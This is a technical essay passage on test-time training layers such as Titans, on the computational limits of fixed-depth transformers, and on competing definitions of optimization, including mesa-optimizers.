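Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, place these layers in one framework. Each layer fits a function that maps the keys seen so far to their values, then applies it to the query. The layers differ in how much weight they give each pair, what kind of function they fit, and how they fit it. Here are three fitting methods on the two tokens above:

| Method | W after token 1 | W after token 2 | Output for query 3 |
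|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| One gradient step per token | 0.4 | 1.68 | 5.04 |
| Exact least squares | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Linear attention's single gradient step would be exact if the keys were perpendicular and of length 1. In the example, the squares of the keys add up to 5, so W ends up five times too large. The exact solution corrects for this, but with many dimensions it requires inverting a matrix at every token, which takes a lot of computation. The delta rule is a substitute that needs much less.

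The framework also includes ordinary softmax attention, a known way to estimate a function by averaging nearby examples. This method stores the examples and has no weights to adjust, so it takes no optimization steps. A layer can therefore solve a regression problem without iterating, and the label "test-time regression" does not by itself imply refinement.

### Along the text, not through the layers

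Sun and colleagues' 125-million-parameter model has 12 TTT layers. On a text of 2,048 tokens, each layer takes 128 gradient steps, but the state at any one token still receives only 12 TTT updates, one from each layer. Each layer has its own W and its own loss, and no gradient passes between layers in the forward pass. Layer 5, for example, starts its own optimization on keys and values that it computes from the residual stream after layer 4, instead of continuing layer 4's.

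In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer takes the next gradient step on the same examples. A TTT layer instead takes each step on new tokens, so a longer text adds steps but not layers. A falling inner loss along the text is therefore not evidence that successive layers refine a prediction. For the same reason, results about convergence across layers don't apply to the TTT layer's weights W.

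One design can combine the two directions. Wang and colleagues mention a layer, DeltaProduct, that takes several gradient steps on each token before moving to the next. This is refinement on fixed data, much like the inner loop of Ba and colleagues.

### Does W converge?

W has no fixed target to converge to, because every token brings a new loss. Suppose that every key is 1 and the values alternate between 1 and 3. With η = 0.1, each step moves W a fifth of the way to the latest value, so W ends up alternating between about 1.89 and 2.11 instead of settling at 2, the value that best fits all the tokens. Exact least squares, which here is the average of the values so far, does settle at 2.

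Suppose that after 100 such tokens, the values change to 10 and stay there. Ten tokens later, the average has reached 2.73, while the gradient rule has passed 9. The average settles because it weights old tokens as heavily as new ones, whereas the gradient rule keeps its step size and so adapts faster. Text changes topic, speaker and style, so adapting quickly may well be better for predicting the next token.

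Many designs build in this preference, including gated linear attention and recurrent models such as Mamba-2, which multiply their state by a factor γ below 1 before each write. Wang and colleagues derive this decay from a regression that gives older pairs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a pair's weight falls to about 37% after 100 tokens. The exact solution to an unweighted regression can keep improving as the text grows, but with γ fixed at 0.99, the solution always depends mainly on the last few hundred tokens.

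A layer can track and still correct errors in its state. If we add 0.1 to W after the first token in the example, the gradient step on the second token shrinks the error to 0.02. Linear attention keeps the whole 0.1 because its writes don't depend on W, so it behaves like the constant-adding network. With many dimensions, the gradient rule corrects W only along the directions of later keys. Two copies of the layer that read the same text from different starting weights would therefore tend to get closer to each other in those directions, even while both keep changing.

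Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this description. In the first three layers of their small model, one step lowered the loss on the current token. The gap between the loss under the initial weights and the loss under the updated ones grew further into the text. The loss didn't reach zero, which is unsurprising, since a small model usually can't reproduce thousands of different key–value pairs. These curves show that the updates accumulate something useful, but not that W approaches an end state.

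### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, made the tracking adjustable. Their memory module minimizes the same kind of key–value loss, but with two additions:

S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

Here M is the memory's weights. The running term S carries part of the previous update forward, as momentum does in ordinary training, so the layer also writes strongly for tokens just after a surprising one. The factor α_t shrinks the old weights. The layer computes all three rates from the data, so it can in principle keep nearly everything or clear the memory when the subject changes.

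Forgetting also makes the memory converge to a value closer to zero than the exact fit, even when the data are constant. If every token has key 1 and value 2, with no momentum, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the update becomes M → 0.9M + 0.2(2 − M), which settles at 1.33 instead of 2.

Behrouz and colleagues tested models of up to 760 million parameters. At that size, the memory module without attention had a perplexity of 20.04 on WikiText, compared with 25.21 for a transformer, 24.17 for a TTT model and 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule model with forgetting. The best version with attention reached 18.61. In a search for a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the memory module succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% for TTT and 5.4% for the Delta Net. In a separate comparison, removing forgetting raised the module's perplexity from 27.01 to 29.04, slightly more than removing any other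 part. The memory module was a little slower to train than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, partly because Mamba-2 has highly optimized code.

These are the developers' own figures, and replication has been difficult. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had no official code and worked from a description that could be read in several ways. Their small version beat a BERT-like model only slightly at filling in masked words, with an F1 score of 0.043 against 0.042. On film recommendations, the model with the memory scored 0.44 for how high it ranked the right film, compared with 0.34 for attention alone and 0.45 for an established recommender. They attribute much of the shortfall to splitting the input into short chunks. These comparisons remove the whole memory module, so they can't separate the benefit of updating it from the benefit of having it.

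In a further test, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the trained network and updated only the memory's weights on new text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer suited the memory as it changed. The test is small, and Titans doesn't normally pass over the data repeatedly, but it suggests that lowering the inner loss need not improve the model's predictions.

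### Using the real objective

An obvious remedy is to use the model's next-token loss as the inner loss. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) does this instead of using the key–value loss shared by Titans and later designs such as MesaNet and Nested Learning. Its transformer processes text with attention limited to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on the next-token loss, updating the MLPs in the last quarter of its layers. The labels are available because those tokens have already arrived. Unlike in a TTT layer, a single loss at the output drives all the updates, and its gradient passes back through those layers.

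Training a language model on the text it is reading is an old idea, called dynamic evaluation. The new part is the outer loop, which trains the starting weights to minimize the loss after the updates. In a toy transformer with no attention, updating at test time helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training. With the outer loop, the same model did almost as well as one with full attention.

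At 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, replacing the key–value loss with the next-token loss lowered the test loss from 2.819 to 2.806, compared with 2.827 for the model with no test-time updates. At 3 billion parameters, the end-to-end model's loss stayed below that of full attention by a constant margin up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the context grew. It also processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, where most training takes place, because it requires computing gradients of gradients.

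Only part of the advantage comes from optimizing during the forward pass. The model already had a lower loss than full attention on the first 1,000 tokens, before it had taken any optimization steps. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only have to suit the present stretch of text, because later updates will adapt them to the rest. Similarly, training Attractor Models with a solver improved the network even when the solver didn't run.

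The updates also store very little exact detail. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked 3-billion-parameter models to repeat it.

| Context (tokens) | Share within the last 8,000 | Limited attention, no updates | Key–value TTT | End-to-end TTT | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 43% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 22% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
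| 128,000 | 6% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 99% |

If the passkey is equally likely to be anywhere, the models with updates succeed about as often as it falls within the attention window, so the updated weights seem to add nothing for this task, although they clearly help predict text. This is hard to reconcile with Titans' success at 16,000 tokens, where the memory worked without attention. Tandon and colleagues tested a related design but not Titans itself, so the difference could come from Titans' momentum and forgetting or from how the two groups trained their models.

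*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) argues that layers with the key–value loss don't work by storing and retrieving. It unrolls the inner updates and finds a form of linear attention, even when the inner model has several nonlinear layers. In the two-token example, the final W of 1.68 equals 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 3.2 × 2), where 2 and 3.2 are the model's errors on the two tokens. The output for a query is therefore a sum over earlier tokens, weighted by how well their keys match the query, as in linear attention, except that each token contributes its error in place of its value. This equivalence alone doesn't rule out storage, since Schlag and colleagues describe linear attention as a memory too. But the same computation can be described exactly as either a sequence of optimization steps or a single weighted sum over the text.

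## What can a bounded number of layers not compute?

A test-time training layer takes more gradient steps as the text grows, but the state at each token still passes through a fixed number of layers. That number limits how many dependent steps one forward pass can compute in sequence. Each layer updates all token positions in parallel from the previous layer's output, so a step that needs the result of a step at another position has to happen in a later layer.

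A bounded number of layers can still solve some problems whose obvious solution takes many steps, provided they also have a shallow parallel solution. The running-parity rule in the previous examples needs as many repetitions as there are bits, but two stages are enough to find the parity of a whole string. The first stage checks, for every k at once, whether the string has at least k ones. The second adds the results with alternating signs. For 1011, the checks for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1, 1, 1 and 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. A longer string needs more checks side by side but no more stages.

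### Threshold circuits

Complexity theorists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1, like the checks in the parity example. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The smaller class AC⁰ has the same limits but allows only AND, OR and NOT gates, and its circuits can't determine whether most of the input bits are 1.

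Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention has to average up to n numbers, where n is the length of the input, and threshold gates can do this in constant depth, so the circuit for the whole network also has constant depth. The proof assumes that every number inside the network has O(log n) bits, which is enough to encode a position in the text but not to pack a long text into one vector. It also assumes that the model answers immediately, without generating tokens and reading them back.

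Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that the limit is tight for a slightly idealized transformer. If the input ends with enough blank tokens to use as scratch space, fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰. If the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026).

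Placing transformers inside TC⁰ requires no unproved conjecture, but showing that they can't solve a given problem also requires a proof that the problem lies outside TC⁰. For many problems, no such proof is known. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion that transformers can't solve systems of linear equations assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta still list whether the two classes differ as an open question. The claims that fixed-depth transformers can't decide whether two points in a graph are connected, or simulate every finite-state machine, depend on similar conjectures.

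Even if the conjectures are true, the results concern exact solutions for arbitrarily long inputs. A particular transformer could still solve all the instances that fit in its context, or nearly all of the longer ones.

### Chains of lookups

Some lower bounds need no conjecture. Suppose a prompt contains one table that lists each pupil's teacher and another that lists each teacher's home town, and asks for the home town of a pupil's teacher. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single attention layer can't reliably combine two such tables of n entries if

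n log n > H(d + 1)p,

where H is the number of attention heads, d the number of values each head passes on, and p the number of bits per value. The left side is roughly the number of bits needed to write down one table. The layer has to select an entry from the second table before it knows which teacher it needs, so it would have to carry almost the whole table to the final token. With 12 heads, 64 values per head and 16 bits, the right side is 12,480, and the bound applies from about 1,220 entries.

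Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to any constant number of layers. In their task, the model applies L functions, each to the result of the previous one. Most of the functions also take a second argument that the prompt supplies only at the end, so the model can't combine the functions while processing the tokens that describe them. A model with L layers fails unless its width Hdp grows as a power of the prompt length, while L + 1 layers need only a width that grows as a power of the logarithm of that length. The proof depends on each token attending only to earlier tokens, and a transformer that attends in both directions needs only about log L layers.

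This theorem shows that one extra layer can make an exponential difference, but it has almost no bearing on models of practical size. For two layers, it applies only when Hdp is at most n^(1/256). With the same 12 heads, this requires prompts of about 10^1,047 tokens or more.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions with two, three or four hops in a single pass. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. Training with a curriculum reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. Three chain lengths are not much evidence about long chains, though, and *AgentVidBench* (2026) notes that the theoretical bound behind the linear growth assumes attention patterns that don't depend on the query.

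### Doubling the length of a step

A chain of lookups doesn't always need one layer per hop. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which each hop goes from a symbol to the one that followed its previous occurrence. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b", because "b" followed the previous "a". That "b" leads to "c" in the same way.

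All tokens can find their one-hop destinations at the same time. In the next layer, each token reads its destination's destination, which is two hops away, and each further layer doubles the distance. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, so six layers are enough for 16 hops. Their proof that depth must grow at least in proportion to log k relies on a conjecture about networks of computers with limited memory. The conjecture is that distinguishing one large cycle of points from two half-sized cycles takes a number of communication rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points.

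They also trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 symbols. The four-layer model handled up to 4 hops, the five-layer model 8 and the six-layer model 16, and their attention patterns resembled those in the proof. In this case, the models learned the parallel method rather than the obvious sequential one.

The same trick works for finite-state machines, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states. The network can compose neighbouring functions in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on, so eight symbols need three rounds instead of eight steps. This works because function composition is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result.

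*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to simulate any finite automaton on strings of length n. A 32-layer transformer can handle strings of up to 64 symbols. The paper gives 107 because it ignores the rounding in the formula. The paper also proves that 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. Each round checks, for every pair of points, whether some midpoint joins two paths of up to the current maximum length, which doubles the maximum.

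The graph construction uses few layers but makes the input much wider, adding n³ padding tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points and call the limit practically unbounded, but the padding for that many points would come to about 10²⁸ tokens.

Their experiments on finite-state machines are more encouraging. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest sequence that each depth could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Doubling the width at six layers let the models handle only about seven more tokens. These figures come from the best run at each size, so a typical run could do worse.

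### Depth as a budget of iterations

If each layer takes one step of an optimization algorithm, its convergence rate determines how many layers it needs. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvatures between 1 and κ. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, here κ, is its condition number. A gradient step of size η multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The best compromise between the steepest and the flattest direction is η = 2/(κ + 1), which in the worst case shrinks the error per step by a factor of

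(κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

After 32 steps, 0.16% of the error remains for κ = 10, but 53% for κ = 100. The table shows how many steps three methods need to reduce the worst-case error to 1%.

| Condition number | Error after 32 equal gradient steps | Equal gradient steps to reach 1% | Gradient steps with the best varied sizes | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 53% | 231 | 27 | 8 |
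| 1,000 | 94% | 2,303 | 84 | 12 |

Varying the step size helps a great deal, and an ordinary network can do it because each layer has its own weights. For example, if the only curvatures are 1 and 10, two steps give the exact answer. A first step of size 1 removes the error in the flat direction but makes the error in the steep direction nine times as large, and a second step of size 0.1 removes the remaining error. A network that uses its fixed depth well may therefore look less like a convergent process, because the estimate may get much worse after one layer and the schedule works only for the number of steps it was designed for.

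Each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining fraction of the error, as in the regression example. Starting from the best single gradient step, t iterations therefore reduce the error as much as 2^t gradient steps. Doubling gives the same speedup for chains of lookups. Each iteration involves two matrix products and may take more than one layer, but a large model would have enough layers to handle κ = 1,000 even if each iteration took several.

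A network can also replace depth with parallel search, by evaluating many candidates at once and picking the best. This works for a single choice, but when choices build on one another, the number of candidates grows exponentially. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, there would be 27,000 possible sequences of three alternating moves, 24 million of five, and 22 billion of seven. A fixed network can't list all of these, so it has to narrow them down early.

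These counts are bounds for particular algorithms. A network may need fewer layers, because a layer doesn't have to take a gradient step and a starting estimate that already suits typical inputs leaves less error to remove. But the counts do make a claim like "the layers run gradient descent to convergence" implausible for badly conditioned problems, unless the steps are more powerful than plain gradient steps.

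### Search in trained networks

Trained networks often use their layers less efficiently than these constructions. Biran and colleagues (2024) studied language models on two-hop questions and found that they sometimes resolved the first hop too late in the stack. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once, so if the first lookup finishes after the layer that retrieves the second fact, the second lookup can't use that layer, even though the model stores the fact. A looped model applies the same weights again on its next repetition.

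Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer trained to find paths in trees worked backwards from the goal. This suits a tree because each node has at most one parent, while going forwards from the root requires a choice at every branch. In a tree where each node has two children, a 10-step path from the root can end at any of 1,024 nodes, but tracing the route back takes only 10 lookups. If the network takes one step back per layer, its depth still limits the length of the path it can find.

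Saparov and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on graph search used a different method, merging sets of reachable points. In the chain A → B → C → D → E, A's set starts as {B} and B's as {C}. Merging them gives A the set {B, C}. By then C's set is {D, E}, so merging it into A's set gives {B, C, D, E}, the rest of the chain. Sesodia and colleagues cite these three studies as evidence that ordinary transformers spread step-by-step search across their layers and have difficulty learning it.

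Their experiments suggest that some of this difficulty comes from training. The ordinary 32-layer network failed in all five runs at the highest learning rate, but it succeeded in two of five when they also trained the states after layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the answer. Its intermediate nodes then became readable in stages. Since 32 layers were enough, failure at a given depth doesn't show that no network of that depth could solve the task.

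### How far ahead does Leela look?

Chess players must consider moves that depend on one another, and Leela's network chooses a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network's 15 layers represent future moves. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

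Researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a smaller version of it didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the best move, then copied the network's internal state for one square from the changed run into the original run. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land became important, and in the late layers, the square where the first move would land did. Replacing the state of the third move's square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the state of the most influential of the remaining squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, lowered them by only 0.55.

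An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing that one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's states predicted the best third move with 92% accuracy. The interventions show that Leela uses this information.

We can't infer from these results how often Leela looks ahead, because the puzzles were selected. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original set. The effects were weaker when the squares differed.

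*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Classifiers became less accurate for more distant moves. Accuracy for the seventh was low but still above that of an untrained network, which suggests that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Leela also seems to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one line, the network often chose the first move of another.

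The same layer-12 head also matters for the fifth and seventh moves, so Leela probably doesn't work through a line of play one move per layer. It may process several future moves in parallel, using attention heads that follow the way each piece moves. The experiments show look-ahead over a few moves, but they don't identify a search algorithm or show that a deeper network would use the same method for longer lines.

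### Adding passes

A language model that writes out intermediate steps runs all its layers again for every token. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can carry a chain of dependent steps through up to 3,200 layers. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each written token carries only about 16 bits of information at most, but later passes can also use the hidden states at earlier positions.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length n. The table combines these results with those on looped transformers. The last three rows assume idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization.

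| Extra computation | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n written tokens | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n written tokens | includes every finite-state machine |
| polynomially many written tokens | exactly the problems in P |
| layers looped about log n times | includes every finite-state machine and graph connectivity |

A transformer that generates polynomially many tokens can simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine by writing down each step. To find the symbol at the machine's current tape position, the transformer adds up the recorded head movements, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

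Showing that these additions are strictly more powerful than a fixed-depth pass again requires conjectures, with one important exception. Chen and colleagues proved unconditionally that, on their task, a one-layer transformer that writes L steps needs only a small width, while an L-layer transformer that answers immediately needs a large one.

Looping can take fewer steps than writing tokens because each loop computes at every position in parallel. On Sanford and colleagues' lookup task, a one-layer model has to write at least k tokens for k hops unless it is very wide, while a model with about log k layers doesn't need to write any. Transformers that loop their layers a number of times proportional to a power of log n can compute what correspondingly deeper circuits compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates when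 precision is constant, but also have threshold gates when precision grows. Trained looped models don't always benefit from extra loops, as the recurrent experiments showed.

The depth limit therefore applies to a single pass, not to a system that can make several. With search, Leela's full engine can follow lines well beyond the seven moves that Cruz found in one pass.

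## Is convergent refinement optimization or only the computing of a function?

Suppose one network finds the square root of 2 by repeating Newton's method, and another returns the same number from a table it memorized in training. If only the first network is optimizing, the difference must lie in how it reaches the answer. Three definitions of optimization classify such cases differently, so a network that refines its state can count as an optimizer under one but not another.

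### Three definitions

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint describes a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If we overwrite the current estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it and the final output is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint calls a system optimizing if it tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way.

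A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a growing tree, which recovers if we cut off a branch. Billiard balls don't, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because water inside the bottle just stays there, and a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to return. Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. If we put a robot in the valley and tell it to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also recover when someone builds a barrier across the slope.

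A review posted beneath Flint's essay says that his definition is essentially the standard notion of an attractor, a connection he acknowledges. It adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed state still in the basin is just another starting state. That is true if every step applies the same rule, as in a looped network. In an ordinary network, the clause does add a requirement, because each layer has its own weights, and the layers after layer 2 might correct an error that the layers after layer 20 can't.

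*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, although its designer searched for a shape that would hold water in. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything when it runs. The paper calls a trained model that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, the objective of that search the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training the base objective.

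In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process, such as training a neural network, evaluates many candidates, and only its final choice matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and every step matters. Some controllers, such as thermostats and plants, don't search, while a chess program plays its one game by searching through possible moves. Demski doesn't think the distinction is sharp, and suggests that it may be more between two ways of analysing a system than between two kinds of system.

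### Every function minimizes something

For any function f, the output f(x) is the value of u that minimizes

½‖u − f(x)‖².

Any computation can therefore be described as optimization. In *Deep Declarative Networks*, Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019) study layers whose output is defined as the solution to an optimization problem, however that solution is found. They point out that any layer with an ordinary formula can also be defined this way. Dai and Du describe most families of machine-learning models with energy functions. For a model that predicts one token after another, the energy of a text is the sum of its tokens' negative log probabilities, so the most probable text has the lowest energy.

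Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about behaviour. Any system, even a brick, trivially maximizes an objective that equals 1 if the system does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. So the claim that a network's layers minimize an energy is not very informative without a further condition.

We could require the objective to be simpler than the function it explains. The objective ½‖u − f(x)‖² fails, because we need f to write it down. For the positive square root of a number a, the objective (u² − a)² meets the requirement, because writing it down and checking answers with it takes only multiplication and subtraction.

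A simple objective can also suggest useful changes to a layer. Average pooling replaces a group of features with their mean, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. The mean of 1, 2 and 9 is 4. Minimizing the sum of absolute distances instead gives the median, 2, which the outlier influences much less. Gould and colleagues mention this kind of robust pooling as a benefit of their approach.

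An objective's simplicity helps us judge whether it describes a function well, but it doesn't show that the network searches or iterates to compute the function. The mean of a set of numbers minimizes the sum of squared differences from them, but a computer finds it by adding and dividing. Similarly, softmax turns scores s into the probabilities p that maximize Σ p_i s_i plus the entropy of p, and a network computes it with a single formula.

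### Recovery, longer runs and new problems

Whether a network recovers from disturbances depends on how it computes its function, so redescribing that function as the solution to an optimization problem doesn't give the network this ability. The output of the constant-adding network in the square-root example minimizes ½(u − f(x))², as the output of any function f does, but if we add 0.1 to the network's state, the error remains.

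However, we can build recovery into any function by placing it in a loop:

z → z + ½(f(x) − z).

From any starting state, the distance between z and f(x) halves at every step, and z stays at f(x) however long the loop runs. This is gradient descent on the trivial objective. If f is a table of memorized square roots, the loop still meets Flint's definition, and we can't detect the table by changing the starting state or running the loop for longer. f returns the full answer at the first step, so the loop does nothing to find it.

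We can detect a lookup table by testing it on a problem it doesn't contain. A table of the square roots of 1 to 100 has no entry for 101, while Newton's method can approximate that root too. But generalizing to new problems isn't enough to make a process optimization, since column addition also works on numbers of any length. If the end state doesn't depend on the start, and the process also solves harder problems when it runs for longer, the combination is more informative and makes a stored answer an unlikely explanation.

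### An objective in the mechanism

Another option is to require, as Hubinger and colleagues do, that the system itself represent the objective, but it isn't obvious what counts as representing it. One line of Flint's program computes (x² − 2)² for the current estimate, but the update and the stopping test use only the slope, so the program would still find √2 without that line. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms such as gradient descent as optimizers, so a slope from which we could reconstruct the objective is presumably enough. But a learned update may not be the gradient of any objective, because a gradient's Jacobian must be symmetric and the update's may not be.

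The natural test for optimization in a trained network is to change whatever appears to represent the objective and see whether later steps move toward the new minimum. Reading a quantity from the states isn't enough. Dai, Gao and colleagues could read several intermediate quantities from language models even though those quantities had no effect on the predictions.

This requirement excludes some systems that seem important. Demski notes that plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile might represent its target but compute its course from formulas without comparing alternatives.

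*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the company Conjecture, draws the distinction differently. A direct optimizer searches for the output that does best on a specific loss or reward, while an amortized optimizer learns a mapping from inputs to solutions. Newton's method is direct, and the memorized table is amortized. Networks can mix the two, as the Attractor Models did when their backbones learned to produce answers nearly as good as the solver's. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning similarly, as doing the computation for inference once, during training, instead of for every input.

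### Four cases

The table applies the three definitions to one forward pass of each kind of network. The row for in-context gradient descent refers to von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which each layer takes a gradient step on the examples in the prompt.

| Network | Returns to a small target set after disturbances (Flint) | Searches using an explicit objective (Hubinger) | Selection or control (Demski) |
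|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | No, apart from some damping | Not shown | Neither, clearly |
| Stable equilibrium model | Yes, for its state | Only for the objective of solving its own equation | Selection, if it uses a solver |
| In-context gradient descent | Only for some disturbances | Yes | Selection |
| Test-time training layer | Only while the tokens follow one rule | Yes, by design | Closer to control |

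Flint gives a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an example of an AI system that isn't an optimizing system. A standard language model's forward pass is also feed-forward. It shows partial self-repair and some tolerance of small disturbances, but no general tendency to return to the same state. The closest evidence of search is Leela's look-ahead, but that evidence doesn't show a procedure that generates and scores candidate moves. When a language model writes a long text, the whole process looks more like control, because each token it writes limits what can sensibly follow.

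A stable equilibrium model easily meets Flint's definition because its state returns to the fixed point after a disturbance. Read literally, Hubinger and colleagues' definition may also cover it, because a solver such as Broyden's method tries one state after another and measures how far each is from satisfying z = f(z, x). But the solver's only objective is agreement with the network's own block, which is not much better than giving a bottle cap the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Repeating the block instead of using the solver reaches the same end state without computing this score, so the classification under Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on the numerical method.

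Hoover and colleagues' Sudoku model is a clearer case, because the energy it lowers is a reasonable measure of how good a solution is.

In-context gradient descent also meets only one of the first two definitions, but this time it is Hubinger and colleagues', because the construction searches a space of linear models for one that minimizes the squared error on the prompt's examples. It fails the other because its prediction doesn't recover if we reset the example tokens' errors to their starting values after the first layer. Later layers shrink the errors again and add too much to the prediction. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3, the prediction then approaches 9 instead of the correct 6.

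This happens because the construction stores the errors and the prediction separately and never checks one against the other. Flint's program stores only the estimate and recomputes the slope from it at every step, so the two can't become inconsistent. The construction does recover if we skip a whole layer, because the errors and the prediction then miss the same update. So an explicit optimization algorithm isn't necessarily robust, and its robustness can depend on how it stores its intermediate results.

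A test-time training layer also runs an explicit optimizer, but its designers wrote the optimizer into the layer, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. The target for the layer's weights moves when the text changes. Demski's comparison of offline and online algorithms helps explain the last column. An offline algorithm is judged only by its final result, while every output of an online algorithm counts as it appears, and conditions may change along the way. The test-time training layer is online in this sense, although its outputs don't affect which tokens come next when it reads an existing text. Demski considers the comparison imperfect because natural selection is a selection process that looks online.

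### What is the target, and where does the system end?

Flint requires the analysis to cover a complete physical system. For a computer running gradient descent, the configurations are arrangements of the computer's atoms, and the target set contains those in which the memory cells for the current estimate hold the right answer. The basin includes only arrangements in which the computer works and is running the program.

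We can treat an equilibrium model in the same way, but the result depends on whether we count the input x as part of the system. If we do, the target set contains every pair (x, z) that satisfies z = f(z, x). Overwriting z leads back to the same pair, while overwriting x leads to a different pair in the set, much as a tree that loses a branch still grows to full size but in a different shape. If we leave x out, each input gives a separate system with its own target. If we include the weights, the system becomes fragile, because changing them can make the fixed point unstable.

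Under any of these boundaries, the target is a pattern of activations, not a state of the world. If a robot's goal is to move a vase to a certain place, the target is the vase's position, and the robot can move the vase back if someone moves it. An equilibrium model that labels a cat as a dog has nothing to correct, because its state already satisfies its equation. Demski compares this difference to the one between a map and a territory. A search inside a controller can only find the best option according to the controller's model, but the controller's success depends on what happens in the real environment.

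The answer changes if we count more than the network as part of the system. Suppose a language model edits a program, runs the tests and edits again until they pass. If someone deletes a file, the model might restore it. The model, the files and the test software would then form an optimizing system whose target is a working program, even if no single forward pass qualifies.

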